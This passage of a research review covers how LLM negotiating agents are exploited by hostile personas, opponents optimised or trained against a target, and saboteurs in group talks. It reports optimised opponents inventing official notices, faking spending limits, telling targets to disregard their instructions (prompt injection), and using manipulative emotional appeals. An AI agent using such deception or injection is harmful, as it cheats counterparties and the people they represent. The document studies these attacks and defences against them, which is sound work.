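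Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half of the money, but it did so much more often when told to act desperate or insulting. Insults barely raised the average payoff, but Bianchi and colleagues report that feigned desperation could raise payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4, a version from late 2023.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran 1,737 rounds of a similar price negotiation with six models from 2024. The item cost the seller 40 units of a fictional currency, and the buyer would pay up to 60. Each side could have any of seven personas, including a control with no particular character.

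| Persona | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |

Desperate buyers paid about four units less than buyers in the control, but desperate sellers gained nothing. This could explain part of the difference between the older results and the test by Liu and colleagues, in which only sellers begged. A seller who pleads for a sale also reveals that it badly needs one, which weakens its position.

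The sellers' instructions may also explain the result. In the one negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print, the desperate seller is told to plead so that it can spend less, which is a buyer's aim. If every desperate seller had the same instruction, the experiment did not properly test begging by sellers. The newer results also don't show that current models resist begging in general, since Liu and colleagues never tested a begging buyer against a seller running on GPT-5.4.

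### Agreeable agents were easy to exploit

An instruction to be agreeable made an older model easy to exploit. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave GPT-4-turbo ten personalities, each a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The agents had six rounds to agree on how to divide $100, and both got nothing if they failed.

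When agents low in agreeableness reached a deal with highly agreeable ones, they took $67 on average if they made the first offer and $59 if their opponent did. Highly agreeable agents did not outdo agents with any other personality. Each average comes from at most ten games, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

Across all opponents, though, agreeable agents earned more on average because fewer of their games ended without a deal. Agents low in agreeableness got the best terms when they reached a deal, but they never reached one with some personalities, including their own. An agreeable agent therefore does well in a population of mostly ordinary partners but badly against the few that try to exploit it, a weakness that its overall average does not show.

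When the players divided three kinds of food that they valued differently, agreement rose from 64% of games to 89%, and the disagreeable agents lost most of their advantage over the agreeable ones. One player valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, while the other valued apples at $3, bananas at $2 and crepes at $1, so each could give up what it cared about least.

Still, 64 of the 130 food games that reached the last round ended without a deal. In that round, accepting any offer of at least one item was better than refusing, since refusal left both players with nothing. Noh and Chang suggest spite as the reason, but the models could also have miscalculated by not taking the deadline into account.

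### Anger closed fewer deals

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none. They used 350 consumer products and five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. In half of the talks, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price. In the other half, it was 20% below the seller's cost, which should have ruled out a deal, so even a perfect pair would have agreed in only about half of all talks.

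Angry buyers agreed in 0.39% of talks, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy ones. Sellers lowered their prices faster for angry buyers, by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round compared with 6.3% for neutral buyers. Even so, 87% of the angry buyers' talks ended in a rejection.

The difference in concessions may be partly due to how they were measured. Luca and colleagues divide the total fall in the seller's price by the number of rounds. Talks with angry buyers averaged 6.1 rounds and talks with neutral buyers 10.6, so the same total fall would count as a larger concession per round in the talks with angry buyers.

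These figures mainly describe how an instruction to be angry affects the agent that receives it, because only the buyer could accept or reject a deal. Buyers with no emotion closed 16.4% of talks with neutral sellers and 7.6% with angry ones, which is a better measure of how an agent fares against a hostile counterpart. In half of the talks, the buyer's budget was large enough to pay even the seller's starting retail price, so the buyer missed a beneficial deal whenever those talks failed.

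This loss seems to have come from buyers reacting to the anger, since angry sellers lowered their prices faster than neutral ones. But in the few deals that angry sellers completed, the average discount was only 7.8%, compared with 16.0% for neutral sellers. Angry sellers may therefore also have bargained harder, in which case some buyers may have left over the price.

Even two neutral agents reached only about a third of the feasible deals, far fewer than most of the newer models did in TERMS-Bench. The experiment used older models, which explains some of the difference, and the set-up probably explains some too, so the relative effect of anger is more informative than the absolute deal rates. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the strongest models of 2026.

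### Confrontation between driving agents

When every message comes with a numerical offer, it is easier to tell whether hostile words or hostile offers make a negotiation fail. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) had one agent bargain for self-driving cars and another for human drivers. In each round, both agents claimed a share of the road and sent a message. They reached a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

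If the two sides failed to agree within five rounds, a formula divided the road in proportion to each side's traffic. Each round after the first cut the value of the result by 10%, so a share assigned after a breakdown was worth only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its first-round value. With equal traffic, each side would get 0.33 from a breakdown, so any first-round share above a third would have been better than holding out until talks broke down.

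Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in which agents negotiated how to divide a road between human drivers and self-driving cars. Gemma3-12B, a small model from Google, played both sides. Each agent was told either to seek a fair division or to get as much road as possible. Two fair agents agreed in nearly every trial, and two aggressive ones in about 31%. A single aggressive agent was enough to cause many breakdowns, though how many depended on which side it represented. When the drivers' agent was fair and the cars' agent was aggressive, they agreed in 63% of trials. With the roles reversed, they agreed in about 85%.

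The researchers looked for escalation, which they defined as a message that pressed the opponent to concede or dismissed its position, followed by a higher claim from the opponent. They found it in all 330 trials that broke down and in only 20 of the 750 that ended in agreement. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because higher claims make the total less likely to fit on the road. Trials that broke down also ran for all five rounds, so they had more chances to include an escalation. Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as an association, not a cause.

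Agents could argue fiercely and still settle if their claims moved closer together. When one agent pressed the other to concede, the other pressed back in 43% of cases in trials that ended in agreement and 42% in trials that broke down. The changes in its claim differed much more. In the successful trials, the agent under pressure lowered its claim 52% of the time and raised it 42% of the time. In the failed trials, it lowered its claim 24% of the time and raised it 67%.

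The same small model both bargained and classified the messages, which makes the result somewhat uncertain. Still, it suggests that an agent's offers are a better warning of a breakdown than the tone of its messages, so it makes sense to monitor the offers when the agent is under pressure.

### Redirecting threats

A threat differs from an insult because the counterpart may carry it out after the talks fail. An agent that always gives in invites more threats, but one that never does exposes its owner to the threatened harm. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) test a way to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out.

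Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a shop leaves the local market. The shop's owner can give the agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that the owner does not share. Here, the agent treats a threat to burn $100 of the rival's own money exactly as it would treat the threat of advertisements. The rival can then make an equally effective threat that would not harm the owner. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the rival loses $100 and the shop is unaffected.

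The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with matching pairs of threats and tried four methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which separate calls to the model detected the substitute threat, translated it into the ordinary one and chose a response. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The fourth method added training for the translation step.

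The approach does not stop an agent from conceding too much, because the agent is meant to give in exactly as often as before. It also works only if the other side knows about the surrogate goal and believes the agent will act on it. The tests had no live opponent, so they show that a model can follow such a goal but not that a rival would switch threats. In preliminary trials, even strong models of that period often gave in to pointless threats, which would not have harmed the owner, as readily as to real ones.

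### What a persona changes

An instruction to be rude or angry can change a model's offers as well as its language. In *Deal Me Maybe*, the instruction for anger included advice to respond firmly and resist requests for discounts, which would reduce agreement in any tone. Luca and colleagues got much the same deal rates when they repeated the test with only the name of the emotion, so the advice alone cannot explain the result. The word "anger" may still have led the model to bargain differently.

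To isolate the effect of language, a researcher has to fix the counterpart's offers and vary only the words. TERMS-Bench came closest to this, and its wording had only a modest effect. Its messages were milder than insults, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that much of the damage in the persona experiments comes from what the hostile side offers and refuses.

A persona also locks an agent into one tactic. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the begging seller had to beg at every turn, whether or not it was working, and the insulting seller had to keep insulting a buyer that was about to leave. A competent manipulator would drop a failing tactic, so tests with personas probably understate how much an adversary can extract and overstate how often it destroys a deal. Emotional appeals can increase earnings when tailored to the target, and an evolutionary search that rewarded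 only an opponent's earnings found such tactics.

Finally, a persona may have little effect on a model's bargaining. Aggressive instructions made no detectable difference when Anthropic's agents traded employees' belongings. A small payoff gap can therefore mean either that the tested agent resisted the hostility or that the counterpart was never very hostile. Luca and colleagues checked for this by asking seven people to identify the emotions in the messages, whose answers matched the assigned emotion in 72% to 86% of cases. That check covers only the language. To check the bargaining too, researchers would have to report the hostile counterpart's offers and earnings alongside the tested agent's.

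## Opponents optimised against a particular agent

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues optimised opponents against six language models in four simple economic games. The opponent earned more after optimisation in all 24 cases, often because the target accepted a loss it could have avoided by refusing.

### How the search works

The opponent always ran on GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its instructions. The original instructions gave the opponent the rules, its private value and the goal of maximising its own payoff, with a reminder that it did not need to reveal private information. The target had similar instructions, which stayed fixed.

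Each round of the search had three steps:

1. The software wrote three variants of each set of instructions in the current pool.
2. An opponent played several games against the target with each variant, and the software averaged its profits.
3. The software kept the four most profitable variants for the next round.

The search ran for five rounds, or about 60 variants if the pool was full from the start. Wang and colleagues adapted the procedure from a method for finding prompts that make chatbots break their safety rules. That method uses another language model to judge each attempt, but this search used only profit, so nobody had to define manipulation or recognise it in a transcript.

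The researchers then ran 20 new games with the original opponent and 20 with the optimised one. Reusing the scores from the search would have inflated the result, because the winning score in any search is partly due to luck.

### Dividing 100 units

In the ultimatum bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Each pays a private cost of 30 if they reach a deal, and both get zero if they don't. A deal therefore creates a joint surplus of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40, and an even split gives each player 20.

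The table gives average surpluses. The last column shows the target's result after it received a set of defensive rules, described below.

| Target | Opponent, original | Opponent, optimised | Target against optimised opponent | Target with defensive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
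| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

The original opponent earned about what an even split would give it. The optimised opponent took 95 of the 100 units in every game against GPT-OSS-120B and earned 65 after its cost of 30. GPT-OSS-120B received 5 units and also bore a cost of 30, so it lost 25, whereas refusing would have left it at zero.

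The opponent earned less from GPT-5.2 than from any other target, but that doesn't show GPT-5.2 was the most resistant, because its own average loss was more than five times Kimi-K2's. The two sides' surpluses in a completed deal must add up to 40, and for the other five targets the average surpluses do. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 games would produce.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many games ended in a deal, but their margin of error supports this reading. If the opponent earned about 60 in each of 13 games and nothing in the other seven, the 95% confidence interval for its average would run from 25.3 to 52.9, which matches the published interval. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have avoided a deal in about a third of its games, more often than the other models. In the rest, it seems to have accepted only about 10 of the 100 units, which is nearly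 as bad as the worst terms in the table.

The intervals that Wang and colleagues present for the opponent's gain from optimisation are actually centred on its average after optimisation. For GLM-4.6, the gain was 33.25, but the published interval runs from 50.6 to 59.9. Subtracting the opponent's original average of 22 gives a rough interval for the gain of 29 to 38. For GPT-5.2, the same correction gives 5 to 33, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

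### An auction, a trade and a shared project

The other games used the same six targets. The table shows the opponent's average surplus before and after optimisation.

| Target | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
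| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The opponent wants to rent a computer chip from the target for a day. The rental is worth 80 to the opponent and costs the target 40, so they again have 40 to share. Five of the six targets rented below cost on average. GPT-OSS-120B charged about 20, half its cost. The exception was GPT-5.2, which charged about 43 on average, about 3 above cost.

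In the shared project, each player privately commits money to something that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If the commitments fall short, both players get their money back. If each paid 50, each would gain 20. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost in every game and lost 30, while the opponent paid nothing and gained 70.

The auction has to be judged differently because a losing bidder pays nothing, so it cannot end up below zero. Both players value the item at 30 and submit one sealed bid, and the higher bidder pays its bid. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent won at an average price of less than 1. GPT-OSS-120B lost no money, but it could usually have won the item by bidding 5. The opponent's gain against Qwen3-32B in the auction is the smallest and least certain in the table, and could be partly due to chance.

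### What the opponents learned to say

Rewarding a bargainer only for its own gain can make it less honest, as *Used Car Salesbots?* found with reinforcement learning. To find out what the search had selected, Wang and colleagues had software group the opponents' messages by wording and a language model name the 21 groups. Most of the tactics fall into a few types:

- **Invented rules.** The opponent posed as an official or an automated notice and claimed that the procedure required a quick acceptance, a very low bid or a large payment. Some messages threatened penalties for refusing. Others claimed that the game calculated or displayed payoffs in reverse, so that a tiny share was really a large one.
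- **Feigned constraints.** In the shared project, one opponent claimed that it could contribute no more than 20, then offered 40 once the target resisted.
- **False urgency.** A buyer claimed to have a cheaper offer that was about to expire.
- **Broken understandings.** In the auction, an opponent suggested that both sides bid around 15, then bid 20.

The opponents also used legitimate tactics, such as low opening offers, questions about the target's lowest price, and small matching concessions. One group of messages proposed an even split.

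Wang and colleagues write that the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, but their examples make this doubtful. In the messages printed for six of the 21 groups, the opponent tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions or strategy, which is prompt injection by any ordinary definition. They do not report how often each tactic occurred or how much it earned, so the share of the losses that came from injection is unknown.

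A defence against one kind of deception may not work against another. Software that marks everything from a counterpart as untrusted might stop an agent from obeying a fake official notice, but it would not expose a lie about a spending limit. Passing a test with a fixed set of attacks is also only limited evidence that an agent is safe. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injection attacks that worked on smaller models, but an opponent optimised for profit could search for new attacks.

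### Defensive rules from losing games

Wang and colleagues used the same transcripts to build a defence. They selected the games in which the target had lost money or, in the auction, the games in which the opponent had earned at least 25. They gave these transcripts to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to the target's instructions and ran it against the same opponent again.

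In ultimatum bargaining, every target's average surplus became positive, between 1.55 and 9.30. In the auction, the opponent never again earned 25 or more. The published intervals for these improvements seem to omit the variation in the targets' results before they had the rules. Including this variation widens the interval for GPT-5.2 from about 21–24 to about 18–27, but the improvement is still clear.

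But most of that improvement came from no longer accepting losses. A few lines of code that refused any share below 30 would have guaranteed a surplus of at least zero. The agents still bargained poorly, since the rules added only between 1.55 and 9.30 to that, while an even split would have given the target 20. Qwen3-32B earned exactly 5 in every game, so it accepted 35 of the 100 units each time. MiniMax-M2.5's results stayed close to 1.55, so it seems to have accepted offers barely above its cost.

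A harder test is to run the search again against the defended agent. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most defended agents held up against re-optimised opponents, while a minority needed further rounds of defence. They don't give figures or report how the defended agents fared against ordinary partners, so the rules may have made them refuse good deals. Reinforcement learning is another possible defence. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained this way did better than other buyers against hostile sellers, but nobody had optimised those sellers against it.

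### Opponents trained by reinforcement learning

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the opponent's underlying model instead of searching over its instructions. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, play repeatedly against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and rewarded Qwen only for its own score.

The two players divided coins over several rounds. At the start of each round, each player received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchanged messages, and then each proposed how many coins to take. They could maximise their joint score by telling the truth about their hands and giving all the coins to the player with the winning hand.

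The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the difference between their scores kept growing. Sometimes the small model misstated which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins. The result held on average over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar pattern. Both targets ran with low reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether more reasoning would have protected them.

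Piche and colleagues then trained an agent to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones. To test this defence, they froze the agent and trained a new opponent against it, a test that Wang and colleagues' rules still need. Over eight runs, the new opponents gained no advantage and learned to cooperate. However, the agent punishes greed in later rounds, so the defence cannot work when it meets a counterpart only once. The training also failed on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family.

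An opponent can exploit an agent's learning after deployment, just as it can exploit fixed behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a very small model from Google, learned independently, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point per round.

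The researchers then replaced one copy with a "shaper". The ordinary learner updated itself after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated itself only after five such periods, based on its total earnings. This rewarded the shaper for teaching its partner habits that the shaper could profit from. The shaper cooperated often at first, then gradually less, while its partner continued to cooperate. By the end, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, although the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The result suggests that agents that learn from their counterparts can be exploited, but it doesn't estimate losses in real negotiations, because the players could choose only between two one-word moves.

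### Evolved emotions in price talks

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimised the emotions that a buyer expresses while haggling. Before each turn, the software chose one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutrality, and told the buyer that this was its current emotion. A table set the probability of each emotion following another. For example, the buyer might usually move from sadness to happiness but rarely from sadness to anger.

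An evolutionary search improved these tables. It started with 20 random sets of emotional sequences, tried each in simulated talks and favoured those with the highest reward:

*R* = *α* · *b* / (1 + log *e*)

Here *b* is the buyer's saving, *e* is the number of rounds and *α* is a constant. A failed negotiation scored zero. In each of five generations, the search kept the best quarter of the population, combined parts of successful sequences and changed some emotions at random.

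The tests used 20 items from the American classified-ads site Craigslist, with prices from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller in all nine pairings. Sellers never received emotional instructions. Long and colleagues compared the evolved buyers with buyers that had no emotional instruction and buyers that kept one emotion throughout. They simulated 2,700 negotiations, including repeated runs.

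The evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings, closed nearly every deal and needed fewer rounds than either baseline. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often saved more than buyers without one, but more of their talks failed. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers resisted fixed emotions but still conceded to the evolved buyers.

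Long and colleagues show the comparison with the baselines only in charts, but they give numbers for how the results changed with the length of the search.

| Generations | Buyer's saving | Talks that ended in a deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement came within three generations, and savings stopped improving after five. A buyer that changed emotions at random would presumably do about as well as the first generation, so the order of the emotions seems to matter.

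The 41.7% saving is harder to interpret because the paper defines savings in two ways. In the main text, the saving is the price reduction divided by the asking price. In the appendix, it is the price reduction divided by the difference between the asking price and the seller's cost. If a seller asks $100 for an item that cost $60 and accepts $80, the saving is 20% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

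The sellers were also easier to talk down than a tough human seller would be. Long and colleagues wrote both sides' instructions to encourage flexibility and discourage fixation on small price differences. They also evolved the buyers against the same sellers used in the final test. They don't report whether any seller went below its cost, so the experiment shows that tailored emotions can win larger concessions, but not that they can push a seller into a loss.

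The paper's discussion of manipulation is also confusing. It describes sellers that learned to invent scarcity and deadlines, but the search optimised only the buyers, so any such tactics must have come from the sellers' underlying models. The printed transcripts do show manipulative buyers. One buyer, with a target of $108 for a chandelier listed at $120, claimed that it would have to skip meals to afford the lamp, and the seller accepted $100. In one turn, the buyer also wrote the seller's reply and announced a deal at $96, which the seller ignored.

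Emotional tactics can also help an agent defend itself. *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) gave small models guidance on which emotions to express when collecting debts from manipulative debtors. The guided small models recovered more than larger models without guidance when debtors threatened them or refused to engage, though these talks took slightly longer. The larger models did better against debtors who cheated or played the victim.

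### Would a real counterpart search like this?

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are small. Twenty games are enough to establish a change as large as 44 points, but they measure only how one optimised opponent's results vary from game to game. Another run of the search might find a stronger or weaker opponent for the same target, so the ranking of the six models is uncertain. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2, and their losses may differ.

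The games are simpler than most commerce. The private values stayed the same in every game, so the search could find demands that suited those exact numbers. The target could not deal with another trader or check prices or rules independently. Some opponents invented notices from the people running a test, which are more believable in an artificial game than in a shop. A real fraudster would have to impersonate someone else, such as the marketplace, as some opponents in the chip rental did.

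A public record of trades can limit the damage. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), researchers revised hostile traders' instructions six times to make the traders as harmful as possible in a simulated market. One early version did little harm because honest agents trusted the public record over the hostile traders' claims. The most harmful version mixed real trades from the record with invented motives and flooded the honest agents with useless proposals. It reduced their earnings by 13.3%, far less than most targets lost in the two-player games. The comparison is loose because people made the revisions and the market had a mediator.

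An opponent tuned to one agent may also do badly against others. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) measured this in competitive games other than bargaining. Strategies from one search method won 78% of games against the opponents they had evolved against and 34% against new ones, although another method had a much smaller drop. Wang and colleagues don't report how an opponent optimised for one model does against another. If the tactics don't transfer, an adversary would have to know or guess which model it faces.

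Optimising an opponent against a particular agent may not be hard when many customers use the same few models, and it doesn't require an intention to defraud anyone. The search needs only repeated access to the agent and a record of the opponent's own profits, and a merchant that deals with thousands of similar agents would have both. Sellers could also experiment privately. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers recorded a buying agent's choices among eight products over 200 trials, then gave the results to a second model and asked it to rewrite one product's description to attract that buyer. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) develops negotiating agents that adapt to the same counterpart over repeated deals, and *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a seller to maximise its surplus from buyers.

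Real traders also have reasons to hold back. A merchant that impersonates an official risks legal action or removal from a marketplace, and a search that rewards only immediate profit ignores those risks. But harmful tactics can spread even if nobody searches for them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents' instructions changed at random and market results determined which ones survived. The instructions evolved towards undesirable behaviour, although the researchers had set no objective and the agents did not know they were under selection.

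## One greedy or sabotaging party in a group negotiation

In a two-party negotiation, an agent that walks away from a hostile counterpart loses at most the deal between them. In a group, one hostile member can also block a deal among the others, or help some of them gain at another's expense. But the others may be able to reach a deal without the hostile member.

### A negotiation among six parties

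*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise that teaches people to negotiate. In one version, a company, Eventix, wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, the city's governor, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group. The parties must settle five issues: the government grant, the location of the buildings, environmental protection, compensation for the neighbouring cities and hiring rules. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

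Each party has a secret score for every option, with a maximum total of 100, and a threshold below which it is better off without a deal. Eventix, whose threshold is 55, gets 29 points for a grant of £1.5 billion, 10 for paying £200 million in compensation and 10 for giving half the jobs to union members. It gets nothing for an onshore site or for the strictest environmental option. A deal with these five terms is worth 49 points, so Eventix should refuse it. Raising the grant to £2 billion adds six points and brings the deal up to the threshold.

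Eventix leads the talks. It opens with its ideal deal, and then the six agents speak in random order, four times each. On its turn, an agent supports an earlier deal or proposes another. Eventix then makes a final proposal, which the software checks against the secret thresholds. The deal succeeds if it satisfies at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals pass this test, and 12 satisfy everyone. If the final proposal fails, each party normally gets a score equal to its threshold.

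In the cooperative game, every agent looks for a balanced deal and prefers any deal above its threshold to none. A greedy agent tries to maximise its own score but still wants a deal. A saboteur scores more if the talks fail than it could from any deal. Its instructions suggest isolating one party by pushing for terms that party would oppose and others might support. The researchers name the victim in one version, and the saboteur chooses one in the other.

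### Agreement with a hostile member

The table shows how often the final proposal succeeded when GPT-4 played all six parties, in about 20 games of each kind.

| Game | At least five parties satisfied | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 33% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 30% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Greedy leader | 27% | 9% |
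| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63% | – |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58% | – |

With so few games, the fall from 81% to 57% is about 1.7 standard errors, so only the greedy leader's effect is clearly larger than chance. The leader does more harm because it has a veto and makes the final proposal, whereas the negotiation can still succeed if the environmental group is dissatisfied.

The two saboteur games are also harder to pass because no deal can satisfy the saboteur, so the final proposal has to satisfy all five other parties. In the cooperative game, a deal can pass even if one of the four parties without a veto is dissatisfied. Abdelnabi and colleagues do not report how often cooperative groups satisfied the same five parties. That rate must lie between 33% and 81%, so it is unclear whether the saboteur lowered it.

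A weak model can lower a group's success rate as much as a hostile one. When GPT-3.5 was told to cooperate and played the leader, success fell to 50%, because it often proposed deals below its own threshold. When GPT-3.5 played the parties that benefit from the project, success fell to 62%, about the same as with a saboteur.

### Who lost

The greedy environmental group sometimes did very well. In one session, the parties agreed on terms that gave it its highest possible score. In another, the group exploited the leader, whose final proposal was the 49-point deal described above. The leader noted that this was below its own threshold, but apparently counted on the ten-point bonus it would receive, according to its instructions, if everyone agreed.

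When the two greedy parties were allies of the project, the ministry's score fell slightly. When the leader was greedy, it asked for more, and the negotiation usually ended without a deal.

When the saboteur had a named victim, the leader's proposals, including the final one, became worse for that victim. The saboteur did the most harm when its preferences matched those of the leader and the ministry, because all three could then back the same terms against the victim. The leader was still cooperative and had no reason to hurt anyone, but it found a deal that its most important partners seemed to support.

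The saboteur that chose its own victim was easier to contain. Its proposals stood out, and other agents wrote in their private notes that one party disagreed with the majority. These agents often returned to the majority's terms, although some adopted a few of the saboteur's options. Sabotage also takes some skill, since GPT-3.5 failed to raise its own score or lower the others' when given the same hostile instructions.

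### What changed in the replication

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with other models and found several errors in the original code. One error showed an agent's private text to everyone when the agent left out the markers around its public message. This affected weaker models, but GPT-4 kept to the format, so the leak does not explain the results above.

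Two other errors could have inflated success rates. The scoring program lowered the leader's threshold by ten points in every game, although the leader was supposed to get its bonus only for unanimous agreement. With the lowered threshold, the 49-point deal would have counted as acceptable to Eventix. The program also used an earlier proposal if the leader's last one was unreadable. These errors applied to the cooperative games too, so they probably do not explain the whole difference between games, but they may have hidden some of the harm in games where the leader conceded too much.

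The replication used two models from 2024 for the hostile games, with 20 games in each cell. The table shows how often at least five parties were satisfied.

| Game | GPT-4, original study | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Greedy leader | 27% | 45% | 50% |
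| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Both models reached agreement more often with a greedy environmental group than without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have made concessions earlier or formed broader coalitions. Chance could also explain these two increases, but it is less likely to explain GPT-4o mini's rise from 55% to 95% with two greedy parties.

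The high rates with a saboteur may partly reflect a different scoring rule. In one game in the replication, a deal satisfied all six parties, including the saboteur. That is impossible if the saboteur prefers failure to every deal, so the researchers seem to have scored the saboteur with an ordinary threshold.

GPT-4o mini's success rate in the cooperative game also varied widely, from 5% to 65% across 16 versions of the instructions with different reasoning steps, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. Results varied with the game's story and scores too. Mistral-Small, another model in the replication, succeeded in 80% of runs of the original game but in none of one alternative version, where GPT-4 had succeeded in 86%. A change of 20 or 30 percentage points after adding a greedy party is therefore weak evidence of the party's effect unless it appears in several versions.

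The best-supported finding is that a greedy leader makes agreement less likely. Agreement fell in all three models, though by only two games in 20 with GPT-4o mini. The effects on individual scores are also supported. The greedy environmental group finished about 13 points above the group's average with GPT-4o mini and 25 points above it with Qwen, and a named victim again scored less. The evidence does not support the claim that any greedy member makes agreement less likely, since a group can agree more often and still give too much to its greediest member.

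In the replication, two newer reasoning models succeeded in 90% and 95% of cooperative games, so the original game is now close to solved. The researchers did not test those models with hostile members.

### Identifying a saboteur but not outvoting it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* uses a similar game but has the same five parties negotiate over 20 different projects in a row. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail but pretends to have ordinary demands. Repeated negotiations give the others more time to work out who is obstructing them than a single meeting would.

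Each proposal goes to a vote and needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. If no proposal passes within 15 rounds, the talks end without a deal. One or two of the four honest parties are hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their thresholds. Every game has between seven and ten deals that all four honest parties could accept, so they never need the saboteur's vote.

After each game, every agent rated the other four from 0 to 1. Agents carried only these ratings, not the transcript, into the next game. The researchers tried three rating methods: agents chose their own criteria, followed a fixed set of measures, or counted good and bad actions, and a formula calculated the rating from the counts.

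In the main tests, with two hard bargainers, agents rated the saboteur lowest in 82.5% to 100% of cases by the fifth game. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement when agents chose their own criteria. For the results in the last column, agents also received advice on how to use the ratings in proposals and votes.

| Model and group | No ratings | Ratings only | Ratings and advice |
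|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

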